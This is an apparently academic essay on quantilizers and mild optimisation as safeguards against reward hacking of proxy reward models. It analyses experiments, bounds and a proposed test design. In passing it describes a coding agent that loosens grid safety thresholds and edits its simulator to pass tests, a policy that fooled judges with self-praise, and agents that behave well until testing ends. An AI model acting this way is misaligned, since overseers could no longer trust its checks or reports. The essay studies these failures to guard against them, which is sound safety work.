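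These experiments seem to have no direct successor from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent test uses soft best-of-n on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sampled 75 candidates from a robot model and scored them for safety and progress on the task. Without selection, the robot completed its task safely 43.8% of the time. Moderately soft selection raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points and did better than always taking the top-scoring candidate, while very soft selection lost most of the gain. This supports less greedy selection outside language models, but soft best-of-n, unlike a quantilizer, has no sharp cut-off.

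Concern about lost performance may explain the lack of interest. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that quantilizers would have a "significant performance cost" because they restrict all of an agent's planning, harmless or not, and that they probably would not be worth this loss as a safeguard. The paper does not measure the loss, and the few relevant measurements suggest that it is small on simple tasks. The gridworld agent gave up less than a tenth of the available observed reward with two or four goal tiles, and at most about a sixth with one. On the mathematics problems in the previous section, with the stronger reward model, picking at random from the top five answers was less than one percentage point worse than best-of-50. Neither case involves long plans, where an agent that repeatedly takes less than the best step could lose much more.

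### Planted and learned faults

In the gridworld, Everitt and colleagues placed the fault by hand and knew its exact size, so the main result is close to arithmetic. With four good tiles and one corrupt tile above the threshold, a random choice is good four times in five. With one good tile and four corrupt ones, the same agent would average 0.18. The experiment shows that the rule works when good options far outnumber corrupt ones near the top, but the designers chose that ratio. It doesn't show how often a trained reward model overrates its top responses.

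Which rule looks best can also depend on where a fault is planted. Khalaf and colleagues planted a reversed order among the top 5% of summaries, which would not affect a 0.05-quantilizer, but a fault that put terrible summaries into that 5% would affect it badly.

An advantage of planting a fault is that experimenters know what result to expect. The problem with the one-goal runs is visible only because the correct average is known to be 0.45. With a trained proxy, a disappointing gold score could come from the proxy, the selection rule or a programming error.

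Experimenters can also check a planted fault before they train anything. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) first compares two fixed policies for a cleaning robot, one that delivers dirt to a bin and one that only conceals it. Over 20 layouts, the delivering policy averaged a proxy reward of 23.9 and a true reward of 3.6, while the concealing policy averaged 24.0 and 0. With proxy rewards this close, a quantilizer would have almost no basis for separating the two. If both kinds of behaviour fell within the top fraction, the quantilizer would conceal and deliver dirt in about the same ratio as the base policy.

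Experimenters have to find the faults that a proxy reward model learns in training, and those faults may not appear under the selection being tested. Wang and colleagues did not see the gold score rise and then fall under best-of-n up to n = 256, so they looked for this pattern under reinforcement learning instead. A quantilizer tested on the same pools of responses would probably have shown little benefit, because the gold score had not yet fallen under best-of-n. A direct test on a language model would need either a weaker proxy or a much larger pool, so that taking the top response does harm.

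## What a gold reward model leaves out

A direct test of a quantilizer on a language model would still use a gold model to score the results. This makes the test practical, but the gold model is itself a reward model with errors, and it scores one answer at a time. Rare disasters and an unsafe base policy barely affect the gold score, although the case for quantilizers depends on both.

### The gap between the gold model and people

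Gao and colleagues measured how far the proxy departs from the gold model's labels, but not how far labels might depart from what people want. They call this omission the main limitation of their work. Human labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to match their intent. The paper's example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

Suppose, for example, that the gold score is the true value plus an error, and the proxy score is the gold score plus a second error. Suppose also that the true value and the two errors are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. By the earlier formula for selection for noise, 75% of any gain in proxy score is then a gain in gold score, but only 50% is a gain in true value. The experiment would overstate the real benefit by half, no matter how strong the selection was.

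Errors shared by the gold and proxy models cause a similar problem. In the original experiments, all of these models were GPT-3 models, and Gao and colleagues warn that their results might not transfer to real settings because reward models are correlated. If both models overrate long answers, selecting for length raises both scores and the error goes undetected.

It is best to check the results against several gold models from different families, or against questions with known answers. Wang and colleagues used two gold models but averaged their scores, which hides any disagreement. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared a gold model with known answers. They took 14 reward models that other groups had released and had two language models write 1,024 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. They then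 ran best-of-n with each reward model and measured overoptimisation both with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and by whether the chosen answers were correct.

Kim and colleagues tried 16 designs for a test that takes little compute and predicts how badly a reward model will overoptimise. Replacing the gold model with correct answers changed the share of variation each design explained by at most 11 percentage points for one language model and by less than one point for the other. The gold model was therefore a good substitute for the truth, but conditions were favourable because they had picked it for selecting the best answers, in a subject where people agree on what is correct. In safety, where another language model judged whether an answer refused or complied, their test's scores no longer had a significant linear relation to the results.

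### What a single number hides

Kim and colleagues summarise each reward model with a number they call the degree of overoptimisation. They fit the best-of-n formula to the gold gains and to the proxy gains, giving two curves f and g, and calculate

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here x is the square root of the KL divergence and k is the end of the range tested. A γ of 0 means the two curves coincide. Reward models with a low γ also tended to give better results in reinforcement learning, and γ explained more than 70% of the variation.

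Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks was a much poorer guide to γ. One common design pairs correct solutions written by people with wrong ones written by a language model, and accuracy on it explained at most 3% of the variation in γ. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could score well just by preferring shorter solutions. A better design compared three correct and three wrong answers from a variety of language models, and accuracy on it explained up to 94% of the variation.

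But a developer cannot tell from γ whether mild selection would help. Two reward models could both have a proxy gain of x, while the first has a gold gain of 0.5x and the second has a gold gain of x(1 − 0.308x). Over the range that Kim and colleagues tested, both have a γ of 1, and at n = 37 both have a gold gain of 0.81. By n = 1,024, the gold gain has risen to 1.22 with the first and fallen to 0.61 with the second. A developer should select as strongly as possible with the first reward model and stop early with the second, but needs the full curve to tell them apart.

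Kim and colleagues found that designs that predicted γ better usually predicted reinforcement learning results better too, but only up to a point. One design that explained about 90% of the variation in γ explained 74% of the variation in those results, while another explained 83%. They recommend using γ to check benchmarks, not as a target. With only 14 reward models, the lower figure could be due to chance, but their advice is sensible anyway because training results also depend on the algorithm and its settings.

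### One gold model is one possible truth

Taylor's guarantee covers every hidden cost that the base policy keeps small on average, and a gold model represents only one of them. Carey writes the designer's problem in a form that makes this clear. In the notation used here, and for costs that are never negative, it is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{c\,:\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]\,\le\,k}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat{r}(y) - c(y)\big]$$

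After the designer picks a rule π, the inner minimum selects the worst cost function c for that rule within the limit k. An experiment with a gold model fixes c in advance, so the guarantee still holds if best-of-n gets a higher gold score than a quantilizer, and it is not confirmed if the quantilizer scores higher. Designers are most concerned about costs they did not think to include. MIRI's example is a system told to make money on the stock market, which has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

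The 1/q bound is a theorem, but its premises still need experimental confirmation. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) apply the bound to c, the average amount by which the proxy overrates the base policy's responses. They ask how anyone would estimate c or decide how much risk to accept. They also worry that a designer could keep lowering q while the results seem to improve, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

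Gold-model experiments can help estimate c. Researchers can measure how much the proxy overrates the base policy's responses, and how much it overrates the quantilizer's choices, relative to one gold model. In the earlier worked example, where the bad 1% of responses were all at the top, a 0.1-quantilizer increased the average overrating exactly tenfold, the worst case. If the same number of bad responses were scattered evenly through the ranking, the increase would be only 1.3-fold. Nobody seems to have published this ratio for a trained proxy, although anyone with a stored pool of scores could calculate it.

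The experiments can also measure how much lower a quantilizer's gold score is than that of a well-tuned best-of-n. Developers need this figure to decide whether the quantilizer's guarantee is worth the lower score.

The quantilizer guarantee requires only that the average hidden cost of actions under the base policy be small, but if the cost of an action has no upper limit, no sample can establish that the average is small. A response that occurs once in a billion draws and has a cost of a billion adds 1 to the average, and a million draws would miss it 99.9% of the time. A reader who raised the problem of unlimited costs in a comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay about building quantilizers from language models, overstated it by claiming that the guarantee itself disappears.

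### Rare disasters

The largest pools in these experiments are small compared with the number of responses a widely used model produces. Aouad and colleagues tested their proxies on about 1.05 million responses in total, to 128 prompts. A failure with a base rate of one in a million would appear about once on average among that many responses, and would have a 35% chance of not appearing at all. Even if researchers found no failures, the true rate could be nearly three in a million, at 95% confidence.

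These figures depend on failures being spread evenly over prompts. Suppose instead that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and leads to a disaster in one response in 1,000. The overall rate is still one in a million, but a set of 128 prompts has only a 12% chance of including a dangerous one, and drawing more responses to the same prompts would not raise that chance.

Even if a policy produced a catastrophic response, the gold score might not reveal it. A gold model trained on comparisons learns which of two answers people prefer, and under the Bradley–Terry formula an answer that scores seven points higher has a 99.9% chance of being preferred. A typical dataset has too few comparisons to distinguish 99.9% from 99.9999%, so a terrible answer and a catastrophic one can have similar scores. The harm may also not be visible in the text, since a wrong drug dose reads much like a right one. Even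 if the gold model scored a catastrophic response seven points below the rest, one such response in a million would lower the average by only 0.000007.

It is better to count failures separately. Researchers then need to estimate only the base policy's failure rate, because the density cap limits how much a quantilizer can increase it. A 0.1-quantilizer can increase it at most tenfold, so to keep disasters below one in 100 million, a developer must show that the base rate is below one in a billion. That would take about three billion draws without a failure.

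Researchers could reduce the number of draws needed by sampling from a policy altered to fail more often, then dividing each failure's weight by its density ratio. If the alteration made every failure 1,000 times as likely, a few million draws would be enough. However, this method only finds the kinds of failure the researchers thought to encourage.

### Failures that require competence

The worst failures may rarely appear in samples from an ordinary policy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence. Its example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and whose reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator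 so that its code still passes. An agent acting at random would struggle to get even one change accepted.

In Marklund and colleagues' mathematical model, the agent knows its environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy reward depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to them. True reward lies between −1 and 1. $V_0$ is the expected true reward of the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of people's preferences. They compare this policy to running an untrained neural network, which is useless but harmless. $\bar{V}$ is the true reward a perfect optimiser achieves when its objective is unrelated to the true one, and they expect it to be close to 0. They define catastrophe as an expected true reward below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between $V_0$ and $\bar{V}$.

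Their Theorem 1 gives the least information that the proxy must contain about the true reward for the agent to avoid catastrophe:

$$I(r^*;\hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2)\right)$$

The left side is the information in bits. Bern(v) is a yes-or-no event with probability v, and $\bar{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the objective is unrelated to it. The quantity p describes how attainable the outcomes are. For each outcome, a capable agent's best chance of bringing it about is averaged over possible environments, and p is the highest of these averages.

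The intuition behind the theorem is that a designer must convey enough information to identify a safe outcome, but that outcome is probably unachievable. The designer therefore needs to list about 1/p safe outcomes, so that at least one is likely to be achievable.

With a threshold of 0.5, $\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2$ equal to 0.001 and p of one in a billion, the bound is about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A comparison label carries at most one bit, so the 300,000 labels in Aouad and colleagues' largest training set provide far less than that. But a reward model starts from a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing. That writing contains a great deal of information about what people want, so half a gigabyte is not obviously too much to require.

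Marklund and colleagues suggest that millions or billions of terabytes of information are required for the coding agent. They get this figure by assuming that specifying a single outcome takes terabytes. Describing an outcome in full may take that much, but picking out a safe one does so only if safe outcomes are an almost unimaginably small share of all possible outcomes.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about similar ones. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to clusters of outcomes that share a reward, and leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. Aouad and colleagues make a similar assumption in their simplified model, but the reward models they trained did better than that assumption would allow. The theorem is a clear account of how competence could turn a small error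 into a catastrophe, but it gives little indication of how large the risk is with a trained reward model.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, which favours mild optimisation. Some proxy and some limited strength of optimisation do better than $V_0$, however few bits the designer can convey, provided that the best uninformed policies are not all equally good in practice. They limit the agent with a KL penalty, so the rule is exponential tilting again. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right strength, and the gain could be tiny.

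A density cap gives a definite figure in the same model. Let the cost of an outcome be 1 minus its true reward, which is never negative. If the base policy has an average true reward of $V_0$, a q-quantilizer's average is at least

$$1 - \frac{1 - V_0}{q}$$

however capable the agent and however poor the proxy. With $V_0$ = 0.95 and q = 0.1, this guarantees 0.5. With $V_0$ = 0.5, even a 0.5-quantilizer is guaranteed only 0, partly because this cost treats every missed benefit as a harm.

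### Whether the base policy is safe

All these guarantees and the published gold curves are relative to the base policy. On a scale that sets the base policy's average to 0, a base policy that gives dangerous advice one time in 20 starts at 0, just as a harmless one does.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers how a designer might obtain a safe base policy. The natural approach is to ask a language model trained on human writing how a good person would carry out the task, but the model may instead imitate someone who only believes they are good. Asking for an extremely capable person improves the plans but also makes them riskier. Lowering q adds another danger, because the model may produce unlikely plans by imitating unlikely authors, such as a deceptive AI pretending to be a human expert.

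The essay also doubts that quantilizing is worth the computation. Choosing from the top thousandth takes about 1,000 draws and provides ten bits of selection. Each further bit doubles the number of draws. A larger model with more training might be a better use of the same resources. This objection is weaker where developers already use best-of-n, since a 0.1-quantilizer with a known threshold needs about as many draws as best-of-10.

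One commenter on the essay argues that it makes the wrong comparison. Quantilizers are supposed to be safer than agents that don't imitate people at all, when the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter considers an unsafe training distribution a much bigger problem than the trade-off between safety and selection. They also suggest training a second model on the selected outputs, which would need only one draw per answer. But that model would only approximate the quantilizer and might lose the density cap, as happened with Carey's robot controller.

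The essay's doubt about the base policy is the stronger of its two objections, and recent experiments make it more pressing. Aouad and colleagues sampled from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions. If earlier training has made some failure 50 times as common as in human writing, a 0.1-quantilizer could raise that to 500 times. Researchers can address part of this problem by reporting how often the base policy fails before any selection.

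### Chains of choices

A gold-model experiment ends after one response, whereas an agent may make hundreds of choices in a row. If it quantilizes each one separately, the caps multiply:

$$\frac{\pi_q(y_1,\dots,y_T)}{\pi_0(y_1,\dots,y_T)} \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{T}$$

With q = 0.1, six choices raise the cap to one million, so a sequence that the base policy would produce once in a million attempts could become almost certain.

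The 1/q limit on total harm assumes that choices are unrelated, so it does not apply if early choices affect which situations come later. An agent might acquire a password at the first step and misuse it at the sixth and last. The expected harm at that step could be a million times what it was under the base policy.

Weakening selection at each step is not a practical solution. To keep the combined cap at 10 over 100 choices, the agent would need q = 0.977, so it could discard only the worst 2.3% of its options each time.

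A better reply is to quantilize over whole plans, which Carey's theory allows by treating a complete policy as a single action. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and the next state depends only on the current state and action. It treats the hidden cost as an unknown penalty in the reward. An algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time, so the computation grows manageably with the size of the problem. But the method needs a full description of the states, and a conversation or a software project has far too many to describe.

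For a language model agent, developers could run the whole task many times in a sandbox, score each run and pick one at random from the top tenth. Taking the top tenth of 100-step runs moves the policy by at most 2.3 nats, compared with up to 230 nats for taking the top tenth at every step. This smaller shift makes the plan much safer, but it may also limit what the agent achieves. If the base policy almost never succeeds at a task, such as finding a new drug, there may be no successes in any practical number of runs.

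Another comment on the essay proposes repeatedly training a model on its own outputs, so that what counts as ordinary performance slowly improves. If developers quantilize and retrain in each round, the caps multiply over rounds just as they do over steps. The essay's author replies that a gradual path from average human performance to a dangerous model seems entirely possible.

### Strategic manipulation

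Gao and colleagues suggest that deliberate manipulation of the proxy could be especially important and could begin abruptly, but their policies were too weak to do it. Demski and Garrabrant explain why weaker optimisation might give no warning. A weak search is unlikely to produce a manipulative agent, and such an agent has a reason to behave well until testing is over.

Later training runs have come closer to this. Liu and colleagues trained a policy that added praise for its own refusals, and the praise fooled more than one judge. But the policy could have learned to do this by trial and error, without planning to deceive.

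The density cap has an advantage here because it applies even to an answer that fools every available reward model. But a risk estimate based on the cap is only as accurate as the measured base rate. If a policy manipulates once in 100,000 answers during testing and once in 20 after release, a 0.1-quantilizer could return manipulative answers half the time.

Demski and Garrabrant also raise the concern that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to remain a quantilizer when it improves itself, or to make the agents it builds quantilizers. A test that ends with a single answer cannot detect this problem.

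### A better experiment

An experiment could avoid many of these problems without much more computation than researchers have already used. It might use 500 prompts and 20,000 responses to each, a slightly smaller pool than the one Coste and colleagues generated. Half the prompts could be questions with known answers. For the rest, at least three gold models from different families would score every response, and the researchers would report each model's results separately. They would train proxies on as few as 5,000 comparisons, so that best-of-n has a good chance of passing its peak within the pool.

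One group of researchers would also plant a failure in the proxy. They could pick a harmless but recognisable kind of answer to represent a disaster, such as one that cites a particular invented regulation, and reverse some training labels so that the proxy learns to overrate it. They would add such answers to the pool at a rate of one in 10,000 and count them separately from the gold scores. A second group would choose q and n without knowing the kind of failure or its frequency, to test whether people can choose a safe setting without that information.

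The researchers would compare the rules in several ways, since the choice of what to hold equal can decide the winner. If the planted answers outrank all others, the expected results for best-of-100 and three matching quantilizers are as follows:

| Rule | What it has in common with best-of-100 | Failures per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | – | 10 |
| Best-of-100 | – | 995 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.027 | KL divergence | 371 |
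| Quantilizer, q = 0.020 | Average proxy rank | 505 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.010 | Maximum density ratio | 1,000 |

A trained proxy might not rank every planted answer at the top, and the difference from these figures would show how well it had learned the fault. Publishing the raw scores, with each response's text and its probability under the base policy, would let others match the rules on average proxy score instead of rank, and test selection rules proposed later.

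A second part of the experiment would use multi-step tasks in a sandbox. Suppose a planted failure requires three actions, each of which the base policy takes 1% of the time, so that it completes all three in one run in a million. If the proxy favours each action, quantilizing every step with q = 0.1 could raise the failure rate to one run in 1,000. Quantilizing whole runs with the same q could raise it to at most one in 100,000. In 10,000 trials, the agent quantilized at every step would fail about ten times, and the agent quantilized over whole runs would most likely not fail at all.
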